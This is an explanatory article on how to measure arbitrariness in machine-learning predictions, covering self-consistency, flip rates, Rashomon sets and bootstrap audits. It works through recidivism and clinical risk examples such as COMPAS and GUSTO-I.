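# Systematic arbitrariness in machine-learning predictions: how it is measured and why accuracy does not reveal it

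## What an arbitrary prediction is

A machine-learning model's prediction about a person is arbitrary when it depends on something that should not matter, such as which of the available records of past cases happened to be used to train the model. Courts, lenders and employers use these models to predict what people will do, such as whether a defendant will commit another crime or a borrower will repay. Anyone who looks only at the finished model will usually miss the arbitrariness, because it doesn't show what other, equally reasonable models would have predicted.

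In *Arbitrariness and Social Prediction*, Cooper, Lee and colleagues (2023) trained 100 models of the same kind to predict whether a person would reoffend within two years. They used a common version of the COMPAS dataset, which contains 6,167 records of people in the US criminal justice system. The news organisation ProPublica collected these records while investigating COMPAS, a commercial risk-scoring tool. Each model was a logistic regression, a standard method that adds up weighted features of a case and converts the sum into a probability, and each learned from a different random resample of the same training records. They then tested the models on people whose records were not used in training. All 100 models predicted that Individual 1 would reoffend, but only half predicted that Individual 2 would. If a court picked one of the models at random, Individual 2 would have an even chance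 of either prediction, while Individual 1 would get the same prediction whichever model the court picked.

These two people are the most and the least consistent that Cooper and colleagues could find in the test data. (The main text has 100 models, but the appendix on reproducing the result describes 10.) The pair shows what can happen, but not how often it does. With random forests, which combine many decision trees, nearly a quarter of the test cases in the same data looked like Individual 2.

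Each trained logistic regression in this experiment gives the same record the same answer every time. The inconsistency arises between models produced by different runs of the *learning process*, which is the whole procedure that turns data into a model, including its random steps. One trained model is one draw from that process, so a developer who trains once and deploys the result cannot tell someone like Individual 1 from someone like Individual 2.

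Most classifiers first compute a *score* between 0 and 1, which estimates the probability that the person will reoffend. They then classify the case as positive if the score is at or above a *decision threshold*. Cooper and colleagues used a threshold of 0.5, which treats both kinds of mistake as equally bad. If missing a future offender were three times as bad as wrongly flagging someone, a threshold of 0.25 would minimize the expected harm.

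A hard cut-off can exaggerate or hide differences between models' risk estimates. With a cut-off of 0.5, scores of 0.49 and 0.51 put a person in opposite classes even though the estimates barely differ, while scores of 0.55 and 0.95 put the person in the same class despite a large difference. Watson-Daniels, Parkes and Ustun (2022) point out in *Predictive Multiplicity in Probabilistic Classification* that classifiers can match on every yes-or-no prediction and still assign conflicting risks.

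Developers normally judge a model by some mix of three measures. *Accuracy* is the share of cases that the model classifies correctly, about 67% for the logistic regressions on COMPAS. *AUC*, also called the c-statistic, is the probability that the model scores a randomly chosen positive case above a randomly chosen negative one, so it measures ranking and does not depend on the classification threshold. *Calibration* is agreement between predicted probabilities and observed frequencies. If a model is well calibrated, about 30% of the people who score 0.3 go on to reoffend.

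All three describe one model's performance over many people, and can be calculated without a second model. Accuracy doesn't change if one person's prediction goes from right to wrong while another's goes from wrong to right. Two calibrated models can also disagree about the same person. Suppose one model scores people by age alone and another by earlier arrests alone, and that 60% of the young reoffend, as do 30% of those with no earlier arrests. A young person with no earlier arrests scores 0.6 on the first model and 0.3 on the second. Both models are perfectly calibrated, but at a threshold of 0.5 the first predicts that this person will reoffend and the second predicts that they won't.

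### Noise, bias and variance

Statisticians divide a model's error into three parts. *Noise* is randomness in the outcomes that no model could remove with the features available, as when two people have identical records and only one of them reoffends. *Bias* is the error that comes from the type of model, whichever sample it learns from, as when a logistic regression misses a pattern that no weighted sum can express. This statistical sense of the word is unrelated to prejudice. *Variance* is the error that comes from training on one particular sample when another would have given a different model.

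Cooper and colleagues argue that, of these, only variance fits the case of Individual 2. The noise was the same for all 100 models because the population was the same. The bias was also the same because they were all logistic regressions. Only the training sample changed between runs.

Still, variance is not quite the right measure of arbitrariness, because it can change when no classification does. Cooper and colleagues define it by comparing pairs of models' classifications of the same person and assigning a penalty whenever the two differ. The size of the penalties is partly a matter of convention. If the penalty is 1 for a false alarm and 3 for a missed offender, an even split among 100 models gives a variance of about 1.01. Halving both penalties preserves their ratio, so the threshold stays at 0.25 and every classification stays the same, but the variance of the same even split falls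 to about 0.51.

Their remedy is to drop the costs and keep only the agreement. The resulting measure, *self-consistency*, is the probability that two models from the same learning process give the same person the same classification. (A prompting method for language models has the same name but is unrelated.) Self-consistency is 1 for Individual 1 and about one half for Individual 2, which is the minimum for two classes. Costs still affect self-consistency indirectly, because they set the threshold that determines how each score is classified.

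Self-consistency also needs no true label, because it only compares predictions with one another. An auditor can therefore calculate it for a loan applicant before anyone knows whether the loan will be repaid. Cooper and colleagues see a further advantage where past discrimination has distorted the recorded outcomes, since a measure that does not use those records cannot inherit their distortion. However, self-consistency does not directly show whether a prediction is correct.

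### Inconsistent, wrong and uncertain

It is easy to confuse three claims: that the models disagree about a person, that the prediction is wrong, and that nobody could have known the outcome. Each can be true without the others.

Arbitrariness is different from error. If Individual 1 never reoffends, all 100 models were wrong, even though they agreed. Whether or not Individual 2 reoffends, half of the models were right. An arbitrary prediction may therefore well be correct. The objection is that it was correct by luck in the training, since the same procedure was just as likely to produce the opposite answer.

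Uncertainty about the event is harder to distinguish from inconsistency, but either can occur without the other. Suppose a person's real chance of reoffending, given everything in the record, is 70%, and all 100 models estimate it well, with scores between 0.68 and 0.72. Every model predicts reoffending, so the prediction is fully consistent, but it will be wrong for three in ten people like this one. Now suppose another person's features nearly determine the outcome, but very few people in the training data resemble that person. The scores might run from 0.3 to 0.7 depending on which of those few records each resample included, so the prediction is arbitrary even though the event is fairly certain.

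*Systemizing Multiplicity* (Ganesh, Taïk and Farnadi, 2025), a review of 80 papers on conflicting models, traces the difference to two losses of information. The first comes from representing the world as features and probabilities, and more training data of the same kind cannot recover what is lost. The second comes from having only a finite sample, and better data or algorithms can reduce it. The review suggests that when the first loss is the only problem, ordinary methods for estimating uncertainty are enough and comparing many models adds little.

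The two conditions do overlap near the threshold. If a person's real probability and the threshold are both 0.5, a tiny change in the score changes the class, and the models will split. Individual 2 may have been a hard case of this sort, but the split alone does not show that. If the threshold were 0.25, a person with a real probability of 0.5 would probably get the same class from nearly every model, though the event would be just as uncertain. A 50–50 split among models therefore reflects how often the learning process puts the score on each side of the threshold, and is not an estimate that the person has a 50% chance of reoffending.

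### Two meanings of "systematic"

Inconsistency might affect people more or less at random, or it might affect some groups more than others. Cooper and colleagues call such a difference between groups *systematic arbitrariness*. In their random-forest experiments, they found it between men and women in an income dataset but found almost none between white and non-white people in COMPAS. The concern is that two groups could face similar error rates while predictions for one group depended much more often on which training sample happened to be drawn.

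Philosophers have used similar words for a different problem. In *The Algorithmic Leviathan*, Creel and Hellman (2021) examine what happens when many institutions use the same algorithm, or different algorithms built on the same data. A person whom the algorithm misjudges for no good reason then loses a broad range of opportunities at once. If ten lenders each train their own model by the same learning process, an applicant in Individual 2's position can expect about five approvals. If all ten lenders buy a single one of those models instead, the applicant gets either ten approvals or ten refusals.

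In that second situation, every lender treats the applicant the same way, and that consistency causes the harm. Addressing one concern can therefore worsen the other. Ganesh and colleagues note that some researchers propose deliberate randomness as a remedy for uniform exclusion. The two concerns also require different evidence. An auditor can test for a difference between groups by retraining models from one learning process. Retraining can't show whether an applicant is excluded across a whole market, because that depends on who else is using the model.

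### From Rashomon to self-consistency

In a 1989 book, the statisticians McCullagh and Nelder warned that data often support several models almost equally well. *Resolving Predictive Multiplicity for the Rashomon Set* (2026) traces the observation back to that book. Breiman (2001), in *Statistical Modeling: The Two Cultures*, called it the Rashomon effect, after the Japanese film in which four witnesses agree on the facts of a crime but tell very different stories about it.

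Breiman had seen the effect in several kinds of model. There are about 140,000 ways to choose five variables out of thirty for a linear regression, and generally many of the resulting models fit within 1% of the best but imply that different variables matter. Removing a random 2–3% of the training data could produce a quite different decision tree with almost the same test error. Breiman also trained a small neural network 100 times from different random starting weights and found 32 distinct solutions with about equal test error.

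Breiman's concern was explanation. If equally good models describe the world differently, a statistician has weak grounds for drawing conclusions from just one of them. Rudin (2025), in *Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma*, draws the implication that the modeller cannot determine which model generated the data.

*Predictive Multiplicity in Classification* (Marx, du Pin Calmon and Ustun, 2019) shifted the concern from explanations to the people who receive the predictions. It defines *predictive multiplicity* as the existence of models that perform almost equally well but give conflicting predictions. In a constructed example with 100 cases and two yes-or-no features, four linear classifiers tie for the best accuracy, 75%, so accuracy gives no reason to prefer any of them. Each misclassifies a different block of 25 cases. As a result, any two of them disagree about half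 the cases, and every case gets a wrong answer from exactly one of the four.

The effect was less extreme in real data but still substantial. On the COMPAS data, Marx and colleagues found a model that was only 1% less accurate than the best one but gave the opposite prediction for over 17% of people. For 44% of people, the prediction depended on which of the nearly equally accurate models was used.

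Marx and colleagues asked whether *any* near-equal model would reverse a person's prediction, and they used exact optimisation to search for one. This search may find a model that ordinary training would almost never produce. Self-consistency came from Cooper and colleagues, whose paper appeared in the proceedings of the AAAI conference in March 2024. They asked how *often* the models that a learning process does produce disagree about the person, and they set no condition on how accurate those models must be. They also criticised the multiplicity literature because much of it seeks better criteria for choosing one model from the near-equal set, which in their view only moves the arbitrariness into the choice.

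The complaint is partly justified, but their own experiments have a different limit. They changed the training sample and deliberately held the other choices fixed, so their results do not include disagreement caused by those choices. Recent work tries to separate the sources of variation. *Same Model, Different People* (2026), for instance, distinguishes changes in the fitted model from changes in the analyst's choices and changes in the records.

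The two lines of research have also begun to merge. *Model Multiplicity and Predictive Arbitrariness in Recidivism Risk Assessment* (2026) calculates self-consistency over a finite set of recidivism models, any of which could plausibly be deployed. Self-consistency then describes how much a person's classification depends on a choice among models that the developer could have defended equally well, rather than how one training procedure would behave if repeated.

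## Choosing what to vary: data, random seed or model

A self-consistency of 70% means little unless the auditor reports what varied between the models. Miller and Blume (2026), in *Diagnostics for Individual-Level Prediction Instability in Machine Learning for Healthcare*, retrained the same logistic regression 100 times in two ways. When each run used a new sample of 500 simulated patients, two runs disagreed about 30% of the time on people whose true risk lay just below the decision threshold. When every run used the same 500 patients and only the random seed changed, no two runs disagreed. Both figures are correct because they measure the effects of different changes.

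Resampling the data shows whether a person would have received the same decision if the developer had happened to collect other records. Changing only the seed shows whether a second run on the same records would have repeated the decision. Searching the near-equal models shows whether some other model, which the developer could have defended just as well, would have decided differently. (An auditor who cannot retrain at all can still vary a finished model's inputs or hardware, but that tests one model and not the process behind it.)

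The choice also matters for deciding how to reduce disagreement between models. Parikh (2026), in *Why are there many equally good models?*, groups the causes by what would remove them. More data helps where the samples were small or noisy, but not where the cause is a missing variable, a training objective with several good solutions or the training algorithm. So if most of the disagreement appears when only the seed changes, collecting more data may do little to reduce it.

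### Resampling the data

Ideally, an auditor would draw a second sample of the same size from the same population, train again and compare the predictions. *Bootstrapping-based Regularisation for Reducing Individual Prediction Instability in Clinical Risk Prediction Models* (2026) defines individual instability this way. This is easy in a simulation. In *Stability of clinical prediction models developed using statistical or machine learning methods*, Riley and Collins (2023) drew 1,000 samples of 100 people and trained a model on each. One person with a true risk of about 0.5 received estimates from 0.14 to 0.85. With samples of 5,000, the estimates for such a person stayed within about 0.1 of the true risk.

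A real developer has only one sample. The bootstrap treats that sample as if it were the population and draws new training sets from it. Riley and Collins set out the procedure, which comes down to this:

1. Fix the list of people to predict, and store the original model's prediction for each.
2. Draw a bootstrap resample: a training set of the original size, taken with replacement, so that some records appear more than once and others not at all.
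3. Repeat every modelling step on the resample, including any selection of features and tuning of settings.
4. Use the resulting model to predict everyone on the list.
5. Do this at least 200 times, and store the predictions in a table with a row for each person and a column for each model.

Each row then shows how the process treats one person.

Researchers must also choose whose predictions to compare. Riley and Collins use the same people whose records trained the original model, while Cooper and colleagues set a test group aside first and resample only the rest. A resample typically contains about 63.2% of the original cases, as *Combining missing data imputation and internal validation in clinical risk prediction models* (2024) notes, so in Riley and Collins's approach most of the models were trained on the outcome of the person they are predicting. A separate test group better represents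 future loan applicants, who will not be in the training data. However, setting one aside leaves a smaller training set, which may be impractical for a hospital with records of a few hundred patients.

Leaving modelling steps out of the bootstrap can make predictions look more stable than they are. Riley and Collins trained a random forest on 752 heart-attack patients, and its predictions differed from those of the bootstrap models by 0.019 on average. They then corrected the forest's probabilities with a common method that sets aside some patients at random, in this case 300. When they repeated that random division in every resample, the average difference rose to 0.045, an increase that bootstrapping the forest alone would have missed. It rose mainly because the forest had only 452 patients left to train on. Some steps are hard to repeat, such as a statistician choosing the shape of a curve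 by eye, and Riley and Collins accept a compromise for these.

The resamples must also be the same size as the original dataset, because predictions vary more when a model is trained on less data. The public dataset from the GUSTO-I clinical trial covers 40,830 heart-attack patients, about 7% of whom died within 30 days. When a logistic regression with seven features was trained on the full dataset, the original and bootstrap predictions differed by 0.0027 on average. When it was trained on a random 300 of the patients, the average difference was 0.03, and someone to whom the original model gave a risk of 0.5 could get anything from 0.1 to 0.8 from the bootstrap models.

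### How many resamples, and what they miss

Cooper and colleagues typically train 101 models, citing standard advice of 50 to 200, while Riley and Collins ask for at least 200 and mention 1,000 as an example. The right number depends on what the auditor wants to know. If half the models that a training process could produce would classify a person as positive, 101 models will estimate that share to within about 10 percentage points, 200 to within 7, and 1,000 to within 3. Rare reversals are harder to detect. If 1% of the possible models would reverse someone's decision, there is a 36% chance that 101 models will all agree, making the decision look perfectly consistent, and a 13% chance that 200 will.

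Averages over a large group vary less than figures for one person. Cooper and colleagues repeated their 101 trainings on ten different train-test splits, and the distribution of self-consistency in each group barely changed. So 101 trainings seem enough to compare groups, though they would not be enough to tell one applicant that no model would have decided otherwise.

Even an unlimited number of resamples would not reproduce real sampling exactly. Riley and Collins warn that in a small dataset, one unusual patient may appear several times in a resample and distort the model. Repeated records can also mislead automatic tuning, because copies of the same record may appear both in the data used to fit a candidate model and in the data used to check it. Such problems can exaggerate the variation, but the bootstrap can also understate it, since a kind of person missing from the original data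 will be missing from every resample. Miller and Blume avoid repeated records by drawing their GUSTO-I training sets without replacement from the larger dataset, but this only works when the developer has far more data than the model will learn from.

The amount of computing required depends mostly on the model. Cooper and colleagues trained several million small models in roughly ten hours of computing. Lockfisch, Schwethelm and colleagues (2025), in *On Arbitrary Predictions from Equally Valid Models*, consider bootstrapping largely infeasible for modern machine learning and instead retrain each of their medical-imaging networks from 50 random starting points. But training a model on a resample takes about as much computing as training it with a new seed. The burden comes from the number of retrainings, so a team that can train with 50 seeds can also train on 50 resamples, though that is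 fewer than Riley and Collins recommend.

### Changing only the seed

A random seed is the number that starts a random-number generator. In neural network training, it usually determines the initial weights and the order of the training cases. Developers often train with *stochastic gradient descent*, which adjusts the weights a little after each small random batch of cases, so a different order can lead to a different model.

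Miller and Blume compared this source of variation with new data. Their simulated patients had five features, three of which affected the outcome, and the best decision threshold was about 0.53. They trained three logistic regressions and two neural networks, each 100 times per condition, on either 500 or 5,000 cases, and tested every model on the same 10,000 people. Overall performance was nearly identical. With new samples of 500 cases, average accuracy ranged from 72.4% to 73.8%, and with 5,000 it was about 74% for every type of model.

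Individual predictions varied much more. The table gives the width, in percentage points, of the range containing the middle 95% of a person's 100 predicted risks, averaged over people whose true risk was between 0.4 and 0.5.

| Model | New data, 500 cases | New seed, 500 cases | New data, 5,000 cases | New seed, 5,000 cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression, deterministic solver | 26.0 | 0 | 8.1 | 0 |
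| Logistic regression, stochastic gradient descent | 24.0 | 8.3 | 11.4 | 10.5 |
| Logistic regression with extra polynomial terms, deterministic solver | 40.7 | 0 | 13.0 | 0 |
| Neural network, one hidden layer | 38.9 | 10.7 | 12.8 | 6.9 |
| Neural network, two hidden layers | 49.1 | 13.7 | 15.4 | 9.3 |

In Miller and Blume's results for neural networks, changing the seed had a smaller effect than resampling the whole training set. With 500 cases, changing the seed produced a range little more than a quarter as wide as resampling did. With 5,000 cases, it was between 54% and 60% as wide. Miller and Blume describe the two effects as comparable, which is a stronger claim than these results support. Parikh cites earlier work with a similar finding, that the division of the data often contributes more variance than the seed does.

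The seed's share grew because more data reduced the variation from new samples much more than the variation from new seeds. With ten times as many cases, the two-layer network's new-data range fell to less than a third of its original size, close to what ordinary sampling theory predicts, while its seed range fell only to about two-thirds. For people in this risk band, two runs of the network reached different decisions 40% of the time with new samples of 500 cases and 6% of the time with new seeds. With 5,000 cases, the figures were about 16% and 7%. With that many cases, neither design produced a measurable flip rate for anyone whose true risk was far from the threshold, below 0.3 or above 0.7.

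The training algorithm deserves as much attention as the parameter count in explaining this arbitrariness. *Overparameterized* models have more adjustable parameters than training cases. *Empirical Evidence of the Hidden Costs of Overparameterization* reports that their instability can persist as the training set grows and that it remains when the data are fixed, whereas the instability of simpler models can come close to zero. But Miller and Blume found that changing the seed still changed the predictions of a one-layer network with 281 parameters, fewer than the number of cases in either training set. Their logistic regression trained by stochastic gradient descent has only six parameters, yet with 5,000 cases it was more sensitive to the seed than either network. Its training objective has a single best solution, which the deterministic solver finds every time, while the stochastic method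 stops at slightly different places around it. Size alone also fails to predict disagreement among large networks, since Lockfisch and colleagues found less disagreement when a bigger network was also more accurate.

On the heart-attack data, neural networks again gave more variable risk estimates than logistic regression in every condition, at similar overall performance. Similar accuracy is weak evidence of similar performance here, because a model that predicted survival for everyone would be right about 93% of the time. But much of the variation affected high-risk patients, and the treatment threshold was only about 0.07. A patient whose estimate varies between 0.3 and 0.5 is above that threshold in every run, so the treatment decision stays the same even though the risk a doctor would quote to the patient depends on the run.

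These comparisons probably favour logistic regression. The simulated outcomes came from a logistic model, so the neural networks had little extra to learn, and GUSTO-I is a single dataset with a few well-chosen features. Miller and Blume acknowledge that when a flexible model is more accurate, the developer has to weigh that gain against the added inconsistency.

### Searching the near-equal models

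What a search finds depends on the definition of the *near-equal set*, or Rashomon set, which Parikh writes as

R(ε) = { f ∈ F : L(f) ≤ L(f*) + ε }.

Here F is the kind of model being considered, such as all linear classifiers. L(f) is the error of model f on a given dataset, f* is the model with the lowest error, and ε is the tolerance. If the best model has an error of 20% and ε is 0.01, the set contains every model of that kind with an error of at most 21%.

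It is usually impossible to prove which neural network is best, so *Measuring consistency via ensemble margin and local prediction variability* (2026) replaces the best model, f*, with a reference model that performs satisfactorily. It also measures error on test data, while other work uses training data. Either change can alter which models qualify at the same tolerance.

For some simple models, software can list every model that performs nearly as well as the best. Parikh cites a search that found more than 1,000 small decision trees within 1% of the best on COMPAS. Larger problems need compromises, such as time limits. *Model Multiplicity and Predictive Arbitrariness in Recidivism Risk Assessment* searched for scoring rules that could replace the one in RisCanvi, a risk-assessment tool used in Catalan prisons. The solver ran for four hours from each of ten seeds, then for up to two more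 hours per seed at each of five tolerances from 1% to 5%. Even with up to 140 hours in total, it could not prove that it had found the best models.

At the 1% tolerance, the search kept 78 models. Two of them picked at random agreed about a random person 91% of the time, and all 78 agreed on nearly 70% of people. The models also had to have similar error rates between groups, and progress in rehabilitation could not raise a person's score. According to the study, these conditions may help explain the high agreement. The 91% figure therefore covers only models that met them, and other models with similar accuracy might disagree more.

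### How near is near enough?

Many studies use a fixed tolerance such as 1%, which is simple but doesn't depend on how precisely the test data can measure error. Lockfisch and colleagues instead use a statistical rule. They calculate a 95% *Clopper–Pearson interval* for the error rate of their most accurate model out of 50. This interval is the range of true error rates compatible with the number of mistakes the model made. The cutoff is the lowest error rate at which another model's interval would no longer overlap with this one, and every model below the cutoff stays in the set.

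The statistical rule and a fixed 1-point tolerance can allow very different gaps in accuracy, and neither is always stricter. On a breast-ultrasound test set of 156 images, the best model of one type made 15 mistakes, and another would have had to make 34 before the intervals separated. The statistical rule therefore allowed a gap of about 12 percentage points, while the fixed tolerance would have allowed only one extra mistake. On a blood-cell test set of 3,421 images, the statistical rule allowed a gap of only about 0.7 points for the same type of model, so the fixed tolerance was looser.

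The choice of test also affects how many models count as equally good. Checking whether intervals overlap can miss real differences. McNemar's test is more sensitive because it compares two models on the same cases and counts only those that one model gets right and the other wrong. For one type of network trained on abdominal CT scans, the interval rule excluded only two of 50 models. With McNemar's test on the test images, only six of the 49 other models were statistically indistinguishable from the best model.

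If a test on 156 images can't distinguish two models, the test set may just be too small, so the result is not evidence that the models are equally good. A 12-point difference in error would matter to a hospital. The hospital should decide how much accuracy it would give up, then check whether its test set is large enough to detect a loss of that size.

Widening the tolerance can raise but never lower the number of people for whom at least one near-equal model gives a different answer, because the larger set still contains all the earlier models. Average agreement can move either way. In the Catalan study, it stayed high as the tolerance widened from 1% to 5%, although the guaranteed minimum became much weaker.

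### Hidden seeds and failed runs

Many developers fix the seed so that others can reproduce their results. An auditor who reruns such code will get the same model every time and may report a flip rate of zero, even though the decisions still depend on the seed and the developer had no better reason to choose 42 than 43. Fixing the seed of a stochastic method hides this variation without removing it. Miller and Blume's deterministic solver does remove it, because it reaches the same solution from the same data whatever the seed. Auditors should therefore vary the seed. If they also resample the data, they should report whether the seed changed with each resample, because if it did, the result combines variation from the data and the seed.

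The opposite mistake is to count bad models as evidence of arbitrariness. Suppose 90 of 100 training runs succeed and produce models that all predict an applicant will repay, while the other ten produce models that do no better than guessing. If five of those ten predict default, two models picked at random from the 100 will disagree about 10% of the time. Every such disagreement involves a failed model that no competent lender would use.

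A near-equal set can have a milder version of this problem. *Be Intentional About Fairness!* (2025) proves that, under certain conditions, almost all the models in the set have close to the maximum permitted error when the dataset is large, because there are many more ways to make the maximum permitted number of mistakes than to make fewer. A model picked at random from a set with a 5-point tolerance may therefore be nearly 5 points less accurate than the best model, and some of the disagreement between the two comes from its additional mistakes.

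Miller and Blume deal with this by requiring every run to perform competitively, whereas Cooper and colleagues set no such condition. The right choice depends on what the developer would have done. If the developer checks each model and discards those below a certain accuracy, that check is one of the modelling steps, and the auditor should apply it to every retrained model. If the developer trains once and deploys the result without checking it, a model from a failed run could have been used to decide someone's case, so the auditor should include failed runs in the analysis.

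## Calculating how consistent one person's prediction is

Retraining gives the auditor a row of classifications for each person, one from each model. Suppose there are B models, of which B₀ classify the person as negative and B₁ as positive. Self-consistency is the share of pairs of models that agree:

SC = 1 − 2·B₀·B₁ / (B(B − 1))

Cooper and colleagues derive this formula by counting disagreements. Each of the B₀ models that predict the negative class disagrees with all B₁ models that predict the positive class, so B₀·B₁ pairs disagree. Counting each pair twice, once for each model in it, gives 2·B₀·B₁ disagreements out of B(B − 1) pairs, since each of the B models pairs with B − 1 others. The fraction in the formula is therefore the share of pairs that disagree, and subtracting it from 1 gives the share that agree.

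With 101 models, there are 10,100 ordered pairs of different models. If the models split 70 to 31, then 2 × 70 × 31 = 4,340 of the pairs disagree, and self-consistency is 0.57.

| Models in the majority, out of 101 | Self-consistency | Pairs that disagree |
|---|---|---|
| 51 | 0.495 | 0.505 |
| 60 | 0.51 | 0.49 |
| 70 | 0.57 | 0.43 |
| 80 | 0.67 | 0.33 |
| 87 | 0.76 | 0.24 |
| 95 | 0.89 | 0.11 |
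| 100 | 0.98 | 0.02 |
| 101 | 1 | 0 |

At least 87 of 101 models must give the same prediction for self-consistency to reach 0.75, not three quarters of them, as the figure might suggest; 86 give only 0.745. Cooper and colleagues use 0.75 as an example of a level below which a system should decline to predict. They also report that about half the COMPAS test cases had a self-consistency under 0.7 with random forests. Reaching 0.7 takes 83 matching predictions, so in those cases at least 19 of the 101 models predicted differently from the majority.

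Self-consistency also rises unevenly as the majority grows. It increases by less than 0.02 when the majority goes from 51 models to 60, but by 0.11 when it goes from 95 to 101. A small difference between two low values can therefore reflect a large difference in how the models split.

### Why the floor is about one half

If a share p of all the models that the learning process could produce would classify someone as positive, two models picked at random both classify that person as positive with probability p² and both as negative with probability (1 − p)². Self-consistency (SC) is the sum of these two probabilities. Its minimum is 0.5, when p is 0.5. The share of models in the majority can be calculated from self-consistency as (1 + √(2·SC − 1)) / 2, so a self-consistency of 0.75 means that about 85% of the models give the same classification.

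With a finite number of models, the lowest possible value is below one half because the calculation never pairs a model with itself. If 101 models split 51 to 50, each of the 51 agrees with 50 others and disagrees with 50, while each of the 50 agrees with 49 and disagrees with 51, so the average agreement is 0.495. The minimum is 0.44 with ten models and 0 with two, where the only pair may disagree. The formula is still correct on average, because if the learning process is evenly split about a person, two models will agree half the time and the estimates of 1 and 0 will average to one half.

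An older definition of variance compares each model's prediction with the majority prediction instead of with the other models' predictions. Cooper and colleagues avoid it partly because a change in one model's prediction can reverse the majority, as in a 51–50 split.

### Flip rate and the model actually in use

Miller and Blume count the pairs of runs that give a patient different decisions and divide by the total number of pairs. This flip rate is the fraction in the formula above, so it equals one minus self-consistency. With two possible decisions and 100 models, it cannot exceed 0.505, although Miller and Blume describe it as running from 0 to 1. A flip rate of 40% for one patient is therefore not far from the maximum, and corresponds to a split of about 72 to 28. The maximum is higher with more than two classes, because models can spread their answers over more options.

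An average flip rate can hide how unstable some people's predictions are. *Arbitrary Decisions are a Hidden Cost of Differentially Private Training* (2023) examines a method that adds random noise during training so that the finished model reveals little about any one record. On a standard collection of small photographs, the paper's measure of disagreement between retrained models averaged 0.11 at one privacy setting, but it was at least 0.81 for the 5% of images with the most disagreement.

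Neither self-consistency nor the flip rate depends on what the deployed model decided. Suppose 91 of 101 retrained models would grant an applicant a loan and ten would refuse. Self-consistency is 0.82 whether the lender's own model grants or refuses the loan, but the applicant has more reason to complain if it refuses.

The *classification instability index* of Riley and Collins does distinguish these cases. It is the share of bootstrap models that classify a person differently from the original model. The index is about 0.10 for the applicant if the lender's model grants the loan and about 0.90 if it refuses. When the index is c, the flip rate is about 2c(1 − c). An auditor can therefore calculate the flip rate from the index alone, but also needs the original decision to calculate the index from the flip rate.

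### Worst cases over a set of near-equal models

The measures so far count how often models disagree. To capture the worst case instead, Marx and colleagues define two measures for a whole group of n people, with h₀ as the original model and h as any near-equal one:

Ambiguity = (1/n) Σᵢ maxₕ 1[h(xᵢ) ≠ h₀(xᵢ)]

Discrepancy = maxₕ (1/n) Σᵢ 1[h(xᵢ) ≠ h₀(xᵢ)]

The bracket equals 1 if the two models classify person i differently and 0 if they agree. For *ambiguity*, the auditor searches separately for each person for a model that classifies that person differently, then counts the people for whom one exists. For *discrepancy*, the auditor looks for the single model that reclassifies the most people, then counts those people. Discrepancy can therefore never exceed ambiguity.

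These figures can be far from an average, as an extreme example shows. Suppose there are 100 people and 100 near-equal models, and each model reverses the original decision for one person, a different person each time. Ambiguity is 100%, because every person has a model that reverses their decision. Discrepancy is 1%, because each model reverses only one decision. Each person faces a 99–1 split, so everyone's self-consistency is 0.98. The ambiguity figure is correct, but on its own it could suggest that the predictions are worthless.

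The Catalan prison study shows a weaker version of the same pattern. Two models gave different predictions for 9% of people on average, but for just over 30% of people, at least one model's prediction differed from the others.

On COMPAS, Marx and colleagues found an ambiguity of 44% and a discrepancy of 17% at a tolerance of 1%. To calculate the ambiguity, they took each person in the training data and searched for the most accurate linear classifier that gave that person the opposite prediction. If its error was within the tolerance, the person counted as ambiguous. Such a classifier can be almost identical to the original. In one published example, it had the same error rates as the original, 32.7% in training and 33.4% in testing, and made the same prediction for everyone in the test set.

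Marx and colleagues also tried a method closer to ordinary practice. They trained 1,100 logistic regressions with different settings for the penalty that keeps the weights small, and looked for conflicts among those that were accurate enough. This gave an ambiguity of 10% instead of 44%, and a discrepancy of 7% instead of 17%. They conclude that this method can find conflicting models but cannot rule them out. They are right if the question is whether any defensible model would have decided differently, but the larger figures are a poorer guide to how much a person's result depends on chance in ordinary training.

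Across the eight recidivism datasets in the study, ambiguity at the 1% tolerance ranged from 4% to 53%, so the COMPAS result is near the top of that range.

### Measures for risk scores

Many systems report a risk score and leave the decision to a doctor or a judge. For these systems, the auditor needs to know how much the score itself varies.

The *95% prediction range* runs from the 2.5th to the 97.5th percentile of a person's scores. Miller and Blume use it, as do Riley and Collins, who avoid calling it a confidence interval because that term would suggest that the person's true risk probably lies inside. If every model makes the same mistake, the range will be narrow but miss the true risk.

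The *mean absolute difference* from the original model is the average size of the difference between a person's original score and their scores from the bootstrap models. Riley and Collins call it a prediction "error", but it compares the models only with one another, because nobody knows the person's true risk.

*Predictive Multiplicity in Probabilistic Classification* defines a person's *viable prediction range* as the range from the lowest to the highest score that any near-equal model gives them. There may be scores within this range that no near-equal model can produce.

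Take a patient to whom the original model gives a risk of 0.30, in a hospital that treats everyone at or above 0.25. Ten retrained models give these scores:

0.12, 0.18, 0.21, 0.24, 0.27, 0.29, 0.32, 0.36, 0.41, 0.50

(Ten is too few for a real audit, but it keeps the arithmetic short.) Four scores fall below the threshold and six above it.

- **Self-consistency** is 1 − 2 × 4 × 6 / 90, or 0.47, close to the floor for ten models. The flip rate is 0.53.
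- **The classification instability index** is 0.4, because the original model recommends treatment and four of the ten do not.
- **The mean absolute difference** is 0.088. The ten distances from 0.30 add up to 0.88.
- **The 95% range** runs from about 0.13 to 0.48, if the auditor interpolates between the outermost scores.
- **The viable prediction range** is 0.12 to 0.50, if all ten models are accurate enough to count as near-equal and there are no others.

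The mean absolute difference looks reassuring here, especially when averaged over many patients. Riley and Collins trained a penalised logistic regression on 752 heart-attack patients, and its average difference was 0.019. But for patients whose risk was 0.4 under the original model, the 95% range was about 0.2 to 0.6. Few of the 752 patients died, so most had low predicted risks that could vary only a little, and their small differences kept the average low. Riley and Collins therefore want developers to plot the differences for individuals beside any overall figure.

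*Rashomon capacity* extends the idea to any number of classes. Hsu and Calmon (2022), in *Rashomon Capacity*, define it as 2 to the power C, where

C = max_w min_q Σₕ w(h) · D(h(x) ‖ q).

Here h(x) is the list of probabilities that model h gives the person, one for each class. D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure, in bits, of how far one list of probabilities is from another. For any set of weights w on the models, q is the list with the smallest weighted average divergence from the models' lists. The weights are then set to make that smallest average as large as possible. The result is 1 if all the models give identical probabilities, and it equals the number of classes if, for every class, some model is certain that the person belongs to it.

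Hsu and Calmon prove that the calculation never needs more models than there are classes, however large the near-equal set is. With two classes, capacity depends only on the lowest and highest scores, which are the ends of the viable range. Pairs of scores that are equally far apart can have different capacities. Scores of 0.01 and 0.11 give a capacity of 1.027, while 0.45 and 0.55 give 1.005. This is reasonable when an elevenfold difference in a small risk matters more than a slight change around one half.

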